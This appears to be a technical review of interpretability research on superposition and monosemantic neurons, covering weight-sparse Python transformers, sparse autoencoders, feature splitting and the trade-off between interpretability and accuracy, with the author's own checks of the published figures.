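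Early layers are therefore the more promising place for a split meant to reduce superposition. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that proving a neuron is monosemantic is extremely difficult. Many of the code neurons, for example, do not activate in comments, so "Python code" does not quite describe what they detect. A random sample of text could also easily miss a rare second feature.

Later work looked for neurons specific to individual programming languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) identifies them in Meta's Llama 3.1 for most languages, but not for Java or C#, which the model represents much like other languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) scores neurons by how specific they are to one language, then switches them off to check whether the model gets worse at writing that language but not others.

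A single neuron can also have several code-related behaviours. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) draws the token sequences that activate a neuron as a graph, in which unrelated behaviours can appear as separate parts. It found many neurons related to import statements. Liu and colleagues list several behaviours for one neuron examined with NeuronScope, including responses to the symbol "#" in comments, the closing curly brace and the start of a line of code. Neither method changes the neuron's weights.

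### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They expected this to make a model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, or to use more neurons than the concept needs.

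Training starts with a dense model. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero, and the share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A removed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough, so training determines which connections remain. In fixed parameter expansion, by contrast, the masks usually do not change after the split.

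Gao and colleagues also limited activations, allowing about one in four to be non-zero, so their results do not isolate the effect of sparse weights. The training data was 35 billion tokens of Python written by two OpenAI models. For 10 billion of these tokens, the researchers asked for especially simple and repetitive code.

Researchers wrote 20 small tasks to measure how easy the models are to understand. Each task forces a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string.

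For each task, a pruning procedure searches for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them. The procedure gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches to reduce both the task's loss and the number of active nodes. An abrupt switch has no useful gradient, so the procedure uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Switched-off nodes are fixed at their average value over the training data, so they carry no information about the current program. Pruning stops at a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15) for the right token.

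At any given loss on the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well overall. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed. By this test, the circuits are both sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

The count is lower for models whose features line up with single nodes, so the factor of 16 does not measure how much superposition the sparse weights removed. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, a circuit that needs only f₁ must still keep both neurons, although the features don't interfere. Part of the dense model's higher count may come from this kind of rotation rather than from superposition.

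### Width and the number of non-zero weights

Gao and colleagues found that, in a model of fixed total size, keeping fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both. The widening experiment is the closest parallel to fixed parameter expansion in a language model.

Gao and colleagues' explanation is that a wider model has more positions in which to place the same number of non-zero weights, so it can express more functions. This explanation doesn't depend on features colliding in a neuron. If one weight in a thousand is non-zero, recording the positions takes about 11.4 bits per non-zero weight, whereas a split with α = 2 needs one bit per weight (calculated from the number of possible arrangements). Two models with the same number of non-zero weights can therefore hold very different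 amounts of information, and the difference is much larger here than in the splitting experiments.

Newgas's experiment showed that width alone does not make a network sparse. The OpenAI models have compact circuits because the training procedure leaves them few connections.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the more flexible units, which can handle scattered zeros, perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues also tried the 2:4 pattern that Kong and colleagues suggest for their masks. It sped up computation somewhat, but generally by less than the factor of two possible in theory.

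The researchers do not expect sparse-weight models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

### A circuit that closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks is small enough to follow from beginning to end. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Each position in the list is called a channel. In the string task, the opening quotation mark and the bracket before it form a single token. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read this token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign shows which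 kind opened the string.

An attention head in layer 10 then moves the result to the end of the string. An attention head compares a number at the current token, the query, with a number at each earlier token, the key. It then copies over a weighted average of a third number, the value, with more weight on tokens whose key matches the query. Here the query is roughly constant, the key comes from the first neuron and the value comes from the second. The head therefore attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the last token, where a positive number makes the model write a double quotation mark and a negative number makes it write a single one.

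The second neuron works like the smallest example of superposition, h = f₁ − f₂. If "double mark" and "single mark" count as two features, the neuron stores both in one number with opposite signs, without error, because a token cannot be both. The two features are related, so most people would call the neuron monosemantic and say it represents the type of mark. But someone who looked only at the highest-activating inputs would see only double marks.

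When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant on all the training data, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The query is therefore nearly constant.

The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the others presumably serve other purposes. On the full training data, only some of the nodes still had exactly one meaning, so a neuron that looks monosemantic in one task can be polysemantic elsewhere.

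A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and uses the average to measure how deeply the list is nested. Because it takes an average, the circuit should fail on long lists. For illustration, two opening brackets in 20 tokens would give the same average as one in 10. The full model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also misled the sparse model. These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's size that the researchers understood the mechanism, although their short description of it leaves out another 59 neurons and channels.

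The researchers chose which circuits to study by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's work. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The researchers suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may be useful to a model, or that their models, with thousands of channels, may still be too narrow.

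To study ordinary models too, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and passed the translated change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The bridges let researchers change one concept in a dense model, but they don't divide its neurons.

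### How many single weights have a clear purpose

The circuits describe a model's behaviour on tasks chosen in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a recognisable purpose across all the text a model might process.

They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and gave those passages to another language model. It proposed up to 100 rules, written as short Python functions, for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they restored the weight only at the tokens the rule selects and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

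recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − original loss)/(loss without the weight − original loss).

If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.004, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.001, the recovery is 0.75. To pass, a rule must have a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere else must undo no more than a quarter of the increase. The rule must also apply to at most half of all tokens, since a rule that always applies would explain nothing.

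The strictest version of the test scores each rule on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to non-zero weights in the feed-forward layers. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights that most affect predictions pass. The drop between the two columns shows that a language model can easily write a plausible rule that doesn't hold on other text, so automatic descriptions of neurons also call for caution.

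The fair comparison is between the two story models, at 9.6% and 1.5%, because only they share the same architecture and training data. That comparison does not involve program code. The Python model has no dense counterpart in this study, and part of its higher score may come from Python being more regular than prose.

A weight that passes the test is not necessarily monosemantic either, because a Python function can join two unrelated conditions with "or", and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked for rules that cover the affected passages without requiring them to be elegant. Still, even in the most interpretable of these models, 85% of the non-zero weights have no short rule that passes the test.

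### How a sparse autoencoder divides activations

Most program-code models are dense, and nobody is likely to retrain a large one at a hundred times the cost. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can work with a dense model as it is. It takes a layer's activations, a list of numbers x, and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. An encoder calculates how strongly each dictionary feature is present, and a decoder adds the features back together:

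f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries of f to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary feature. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. In its basic form, training minimises the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

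The penalty also shrinks the activations of the features that remain. Suppose that x has strength 3 along a single dictionary direction of length 1. The activation a that minimises (3 − a)² + λa is 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is 2.5 instead of 3, and any feature with a strength below 0.5 gets an activation of zero. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. Top-K SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and penalise the number of active features instead of their strength.

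In all these designs the reconstruction is only approximate, which is why the vision model described earlier lost accuracy with most SAEs.

### Dictionary features that split

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and the features change with it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a dictionary feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it became three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. This is called feature splitting. Feature splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only divided broad features into narrower ones until they reached a final set.

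Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether there is a canonical set of units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 dictionary features each, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

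Some of the transferred features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information that it lacked. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information that a similar feature in the smaller SAE already represented. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, so a small dictionary is incomplete as well as coarse.

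Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features of a smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of shapes that have one of three colours and one of three forms. A small dictionary needs six features, one for each colour and form, and uses two to represent a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only one for a blue square.

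The loss rewards combining colour and shape into one feature even if the two are unrelated. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have strength 1, the penalty for using them separately is 2λ. A single direction halfway between them needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ for the same reconstruction. Program code has many such combinations. Ten keywords in five languages need 15 dictionary features if keyword and language are separate, and 50 if each pair has its own feature, like the neuron that fires on "return" in Go.

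Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to see whether the features of a large dictionary can be broken down further. This "meta-SAE" described each of the original dictionary's 49,152 directions with about four of its own 2,304 features. The feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into features for science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

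The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from exact. Like any SAE, it is trained to find sparse descriptions, so finding parts doesn't prove that the language model uses them. The parts closely resembled the features of similarly sized SAEs trained directly on the model's activations, which is stronger evidence than the decomposition alone. Replacing the parts with those features reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly.

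If one dictionary represents "Einstein" as a single unit and another as a combination of units, and both reconstruct the activations reasonably well, the activations do not determine which description is right. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and did not rule out that another method could find such a list. This problem did not arise in the Boolean experiments, because the formula fixed the clauses, but to split a language model's neurons by feature, researchers must first decide how fine the features should be.

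Geometry also limits how well dictionary features can represent concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. A dictionary feature with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from all other inputs.

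The condition that exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true holds for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, so no flat boundary can separate them. Two dictionary features can separate them if one is active when x₁ + x₂ is more than ½, the other is active when it is less than 1½, and the condition counts as true only when both are active. (This example applies Zhang and colleagues' theorem but is not from their paper.) No number of features combined in this way can isolate a concept that surrounds other inputs on all sides. The researchers therefore regard feature splitting as a partial remedy for polysemanticity.

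### Detecting and correcting faulty programs

The most direct test of dictionary features in program code is whether they reveal mistakes or help to fix them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) gave the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 about 1,000 short Python problems, and it solved 29.9% of them. They used ready-made SAEs for all 26 layers to examine the activations just before the model began to write its answer. They then chose the dictionary features that best distinguished the problems it would solve from those it would get wrong.

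One feature is reported to detect incorrect programs reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong programs that are flagged. But about 70% of the programs were wrong, so a detector that flagged every program would also score highly. The last column is calculated from the pass rate of 29.9%.

| Dictionary feature | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if every program is flagged |
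|---|---|---|---|---|
| For incorrect programs | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| For correct programs | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

At the chosen threshold, the error detector does no better than flagging every program. The feature for correct programs, which Tahimic and Cheng consider a failure, improves more on its own baseline. Both features scored about 0.6 on a measure that does not depend on the threshold or on the share of wrong programs. Chance is 0.5, so both carry a little information.

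The error feature was polysemantic too. It responded mainly to words for "none", but also to foreign-language tokens, which Tahimic and Cheng take as evidence that SAEs do not fully solve polysemanticity.

They also tried steering, which means adding the direction of a dictionary feature to the model's activations while it writes. They chose a feature that was active more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones. Steering fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Across 1,000 problems, it would repair about 28 programs and break about 44, lowering the pass rate from 29.9% to about 28.3% (calculated from the published rates).

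Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a mistake. But at the precision and recall above, that feature flags about 98% of programs, including nearly all of the correct ones, so the restriction would prevent little of the damage. A stricter threshold might help, but they do not report results for one.

Another experiment changed the weights so that the model could no longer write the steering direction into its residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control direction. The model often produced comments or nothing instead of code, which suggests that the direction matters for writing code in general and not specifically for writing it correctly.

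*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) instead gives many dictionary features at once to a simple classifier, such as a random forest, which learns to recognise functions with bugs. This could well detect more bugs than a single feature does, but it doesn't change the language model or the code it writes.

### Splitting neurons along syntax

No published study seems to have split the neurons of a program-code model along syntactic or logical structure. DUNE found sub-neurons for HTML tags and class definitions, but it studied general-purpose language models and used no information about syntax. The sparse Python models have neurons for brackets and quotation marks, but these formed during training rather than by splitting existing neurons.

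A parser could supply labels for splitting a neuron into sparser units, but it labels tokens, and the split has to divide the neuron's inputs. In a transformer, these inputs are the channels of the residual stream, and in a dense model each channel can carry parts of many features. Kong and colleagues had the same problem when a learned embedding mixed the variables of their formulas.

The sparse Python models would be an easier place to start, because some of their channels correspond to recognisable concepts and OpenAI has released the weights and circuits. Researchers could split the neurons that remain polysemantic by the kind of syntax their input channels carry, split the same neurons into random input groups of equal size, and compare the two methods on the 20 tasks. These neurons have so few connections, though, that researchers would learn little about how to split a neuron with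 thousands of inputs.

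## What is given up in accuracy, and what is held fixed

OpenAI's sparse Python models need at least a hundred times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. DUNE leaves a network's accuracy unchanged, and fixed parameter expansion raises it. The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is therefore well defined only once we specify what is held fixed, such as the number of non-zero weights, the number of neurons, the computation or the network's function.

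### What each method holds fixed

Whether splitting improves accuracy can depend on what is held fixed. Kong and colleagues used a random split to raise an eight-neuron classifier's accuracy on CLIP-encoded CIFAR-100 images from 57.8% to 65.9%, a gain of 8.1 points at a fixed number of non-zero weights. But the split network has at least 16 neurons, and a dense network with 16 neurons reached 69.7%. At a fixed number of neurons, the split network is therefore at least 3.8 points worse (calculated from the published accuracies). It is also worse at fixed computation on hardware that cannot skip zeros.

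The four main methods differ in the same way.

| Method | Held fixed | Gained | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPE, clause-aligned, eight clauses | Number of non-zero weights | Accuracy rises from 78.7% to 99.4% | Twice as many neurons |
| Exact split (DUNE), vision transformer | The network's function | Coherence score rises from 36.2 to 64.85 | About 17% more running time |
| Matching Pursuit SAE, same transformer | The original weights, but not the function | Coherence score rises from 36.2 to 56.92 | About 1.4 points of accuracy |
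| Weight-sparse training, Python models | Overall quality of predictions | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

Only the SAE row shows the trade-off that most people have in mind, and even there the loss comes from reconstruction error.

An exact match is easy to get if it is the only goal. Principal component analysis, which rotates a layer's activations onto new axes, also loses no information, but Bağcı and colleagues do not consider it an effective way to separate concepts.

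### When removing superposition costs accuracy

The argument that monosemanticity reduces accuracy applies when the number of neurons is fixed. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each neuron may keep only one, the layer has to drop the rest.

The earlier example of two features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, shows when this matters. (The calculations follow from the example and are not published findings.) Suppose each feature is present with probability p. The shared neuron produces 2p² errors per input on average, because both readings fail when both features are present. A monosemantic neuron that stores only f₁ produces p errors, because it always misses f₂. Sharing therefore produces fewer errors when p is below one half. If each feature occurs once in a hundred inputs, making the neuron monosemantic multiplies the errors by 50.

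The answer changes if one feature matters more. Suppose an error on f₁ costs a times as much as an error on f₂. Sharing then costs (a + 1)p², and it is better only if

p < 1/(a + 1).

With a = 9, the features have to occur in fewer than one input in ten.

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared polysemantic and monosemantic features in a toy model with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions, where the task was to name the strongest concept in each input. Polysemantic features were more accurate on clean data. The monosemantic features covered only 20 concepts, so they omitted the strongest concept for half of the inputs. For those inputs, a classifier could do no better than guess among the 20 missing concepts, which limited its overall accuracy to 52.5% (calculated from the set-up).

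### When interference costs accuracy

Kong and colleagues argue instead that interference itself causes errors. The soft AND with a second clause does misfire. Using a separate neuron for each clause would prevent this, but that comparison gives the network an extra neuron.

If training always found the best weights for a given width, a network would share a neuron between features only when sharing lowered its loss. Making it monosemantic at the same width could then never improve its results on the kind of data it was trained on. A more monosemantic network can be more accurate only when one of these conditions is different. The network may have more neurons, as after a split. Training may have stopped at a poor solution, as it did with the eight-neuron Boolean network. Or the data may contain noise that was absent when the network learned its features.

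The two arguments are compatible because a narrow layer can be best used with superposition and still make more errors than a wider layer would.

### Monosemantic toy models without higher loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed that some polysemanticity can be removed without losing accuracy, even when the network's width stays the same. Their main task has 512 features, each present in one example in 64, so each example has about eight. A fixed random projection compresses them into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer has to recover all 512.

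Each neuron's monosemanticity was measured by switching on one feature at a time and dividing the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. Neurons that scored above 0.999 counted as monosemantic.

Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending only on the learning rate. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. At low rates, many neurons responded to most features. These networks have two neurons per feature, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain their polysemanticity. It depends on which solution training reaches, like the incidental polysemanticity that Lecomte and colleagues describe.

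The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A neuron with a negative bias does not fire on weak signals, which in this task are mostly interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. No neuron could fire or learn at first, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until the neurons became active. They turned the decay off for the second half of training so it could not distort the final result. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried.

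They then varied the number of neurons and compared networks that started with negative biases with networks that did not.

| Hidden neurons, for 512 features | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | no visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

The last two rows fit the account above, in which giving a neuron to one feature takes it away from others only when the network has fewer neurons than features. The first row is less informative because the narrowest networks had few monosemantic neurons however they started. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively explain polysemanticity as the way a network compensates for having too few neurons.

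Even the most monosemantic networks still had some polysemantic neurons. With 64 inputs, there were 65 polysemantic neurons, which together raised each output slightly in proportion to its feature's apparent strength. This improved the estimates because a weak signal sometimes comes from a real feature. Forcing these neurons to be monosemantic would presumably have raised the loss.

The result also depends on sparse inputs. As features became more common, monosemantic neurons became rarer, and almost none remained when about 128 features were present at once, twice the number of inputs.

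### Why sparse weights failed in 2022 and helped in 2025

Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but increased the computation needed to run them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this increase by removing connections at random and keeping the remaining pattern fixed. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better with the same amount of computation. The researchers called their attempt naive and thought a more sophisticated one might work.

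Three years later, Kong and colleagues reported that wider, sparser networks did better. A difference in budget does not explain their disagreement with Jermyn and colleagues. If computation is measured by counting multiplications by non-zero weights, the earlier work held nearly the same quantity fixed as FPE does.

The output layer is a more likely reason. In the feature-recovery task, a monosemantic neuron is useful only if it connects to the output for its own feature. If each connection survives with probability one half, half of the possible pairings of neurons and features are lost before training begins. FPE starts with a trained network and removes the smallest weights, so it mostly keeps the connections that matter.

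The tasks also differ in how many inputs carry each feature. A Boolean clause involves four inputs, and one sub-neuron can receive all of them. A random projection spreads every feature over all 64 inputs, so a neuron that receives only some of them cannot separate the features as well. CLIP's features are probably spread over many inputs too, but random splits still helped there, so this difference cannot be the whole explanation.

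Width may explain the rest of the difference between the two results. FPE's large gains on images came from very narrow networks with hundreds of inputs, whereas the monosemantic networks of 2022 had hundreds of neurons and only 64 inputs. The control with overlapping masks, the version of FPE closest to the 2022 attempt, also helped only in narrow networks. The two results may therefore show the same effect of width at opposite extremes. Applying FPE to the feature-recovery task at several widths would test this directly, and the networks are small enough that it would take little compute.

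### Monosemantic features and noisy labels

Most of the dispute over larger networks is about methods that change a network's features without splitting its neurons. Zhang and colleagues argue for encouraging monosemanticity because it makes a network robust to bad data.

They trained ResNet-18 without labels, by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. They obtained more monosemantic features either by training an SAE on the finished network and using its dictionary features, or by non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), which puts a ReLU on the network's output during training. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them, with a given share of the training labels wrong. The results below are for ImageNet-100, and the test labels were correct.

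| Wrong labels in training | Ordinary features | SAE features | NCL features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The task is still possible with 90% wrong labels, because the errors spread over 99 other classes, so the right label is about eleven times as common as any particular wrong one.

With clean labels, the SAE lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points here, less than most SAEs did in the vision transformer described earlier. The networks differ, and so does what is held fixed, because Zhang and colleagues trained a new classifier on the dictionary features instead of passing a reconstruction to the old one. Monosemantic features can still come with lower accuracy, as on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where NCL was 1.7 points worse than ordinary training.

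To explain the robustness, Zhang and colleagues analyse a single neuron and two concepts, x₁ and x₂, where the label is whichever concept is stronger. A monosemantic neuron stores x₁, and a polysemantic one stores x₁ − x₂. They score each neuron by the distance between the two class means, divided by the product of the two class standard deviations. The polysemantic neuron scores higher on clean labels, but according to their theorem, the monosemantic one scores at least as high when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong.

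This score is a poor guide to accuracy. The sign of x₁ − x₂ always gives the right label, and random errors in fewer than half of the labels do not move the best threshold away from zero. With enough examples, the polysemantic neuron therefore still gives the right label every time, while the best threshold on x₁ alone is right about 76% of the time (calculated from their model, leaving out ties). The score also depends on the units, because halving a neuron's output doubles the score.

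A more plausible explanation is overfitting, where the classifier memorizes the wrong labels. Another of their experiments supports this. When they trained a whole network further on 10% of the labelled pictures, the version with a ReLU on its features was less accurate on the training pictures but up to 3.9 points more accurate on new ones.

The gains may not come from monosemanticity. SAE and NCL features are also sparse and mostly non-negative, and either property could limit overfitting. A control with equally sparse but polysemantic features would separate these effects. The measure of monosemanticity also makes the cause harder to identify. It is the share of a neuron's activating pictures that belong to the most common class, so a neuron that detects wheels on cars, buses and bicycles would score badly even though it has one clear meaning.

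The same doubt applies to Zhang and colleagues' test on a language model. They added ReLUs to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this gave 94.84% accuracy on a sentiment task, compared with 92.78% for ordinary LoRA, and lowered a score for unsafe answers from 7.90 to 3.53. On a second dataset, which trains the model to follow instructions, the unsafe-answer scores were nearly the same, at 6.04 with the ReLUs and 6.12 without. They report how many of the added activations were zero, but not whether any neuron became more monosemantic.

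### Attempts to inhibit monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, start from the opposite hypothesis, that large models do well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Their main clue is that switching off a neuron that responds to French text raises the loss on French less in larger Pythia models. But a larger model may have several such neurons, so losing one matters less. Jermyn and colleagues found that the number of monosemantic neurons in their toy networks rose with width.

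Their method looks for monosemantic neurons during training with the score

φ = (z − z̄)²/S²,

where z is the neuron's current activation, z̄ its average and S² its variance. The score is high when a neuron responds strongly to a rare input. It does not count the kinds of input, however. A neuron that is 1 on one input in a hundred and otherwise 0 scores 99 when it fires, whether those inputs share one feature or divide evenly between two unrelated ones (calculated from the definition).

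When a neuron scores highly, the method sends its average value to the later layers, so they cannot use its real activation. The method also reverses the gradient that flows back to the neuron, so that training pushes the real activation towards the average. Simply replacing the activation does not have this effect, and one simple version pushes the activation further from the average.

| Task | Original | Inhibited | Inhibited, with tuned settings |
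|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average language score | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin-T, 28 million parameters, ImageNet | 80.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin-S, 50 million | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Swin-B, 88 million | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

The gains are small, and Wang and colleagues report that they are statistically significant. More than three quarters of the total gain for BERT comes from two of the nine scores. Among the image models, the largest gained least, although the hypothesis suggests that larger models should gain more. In Swin-B, the method lowered φ by an average of 0.013% per update, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute the small change to the low learning rate used in fine-tuning.

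The two simple versions raise φ in Swin-B, yet they improved the accuracy of Swin-T and Swin-S by 0.1 and 0.2 points, nearly as much as the full method. The evidence is mixed, because one of them lowered the accuracy of Swin-B by 0.5 points. Still, part of the benefit may come from occasionally hiding a neuron from later layers, which discourages the network from relying on any single neuron, whatever it represents.

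Wang and colleagues expect larger gains from using the method throughout training. They tested this only in a small rainfall-forecasting model, where it reduced one measure of error by 0.18% and another by 1.29%.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity* (2024) finds no clear relation between a model's size and how monosemantic it is. The study examines preference optimisation, which trains a language model to favour the answers people prefer. This training made the models more monosemantic by the study's measure, and adding a penalty on correlated features improved alignment on three datasets.

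That measure relies on decorrelation, but uncorrelated neurons can still be polysemantic. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, the two polysemantic neurons are uncorrelated if the features are independent and equally variable. The study describes its measure as a proxy and much of its analysis as ad hoc.

Neither side has changed the number of features per neuron in a large model while keeping everything else the same. The largest and most consistent differences appear with noisy labels, but they concern robustness. With clean labels, the differences are at most a point or two in either direction.

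### Interference in small vision models

Small networks for phones and cameras have few neurons to spare, so they are a good place to look for harm from interference. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress interference in several designs and measured how much accuracy each one lost.

They used SoLU, a function that multiplies each activation by its softmax value and so favours the strongest activations. For example, activations of 3 and 1 become about 2.64 and 0.12 before the rescaling that follows, which raises their ratio from 3:1 to about 22:1. They added SoLU to bottlenecks, blocks that change the number of channels and then change it back, and put every type of block into the same surrounding network.

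On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by nearly 50% with the inverted bottlenecks of MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, which filter the picture after widening it to more channels. Accuracy changed by about 1% with the ConvNeXt design, which filters before widening. Giving the inverted bottleneck ConvNeXt's method of rescaling activations reduced its accuracy loss to 17%, and giving ConvNeXt the older method raised its accuracy loss to 6%.

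Hollard and colleagues conclude that the MobileNet designs scale poorly below about 1.5 million parameters because they depend on interference. On ImageNet, for example, a MobileNetV3 with 1.6 million parameters reaches 58% accuracy, while the older MobileNetV1 reaches 63.7% with 1.3 million.

The first part of this conclusion supports the view that superposition is useful, since suppressing it in a network built around it greatly worsened performance. The second supports the view that interference is harmful, since designs that did not need it performed better. Both could be true, but the evidence for the second is indirect because MobileNetV1 and MobileNetV3 differ in many ways besides interference.

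SoLU also shrinks weak activations whether they are interference or real features. In MobileNetV3, the features were mostly close to orthogonal without SoLU and overlapped more with it. The drop of nearly 50% therefore shows how much accuracy this design loses with SoLU, not how much a network would lose if interference were removed.
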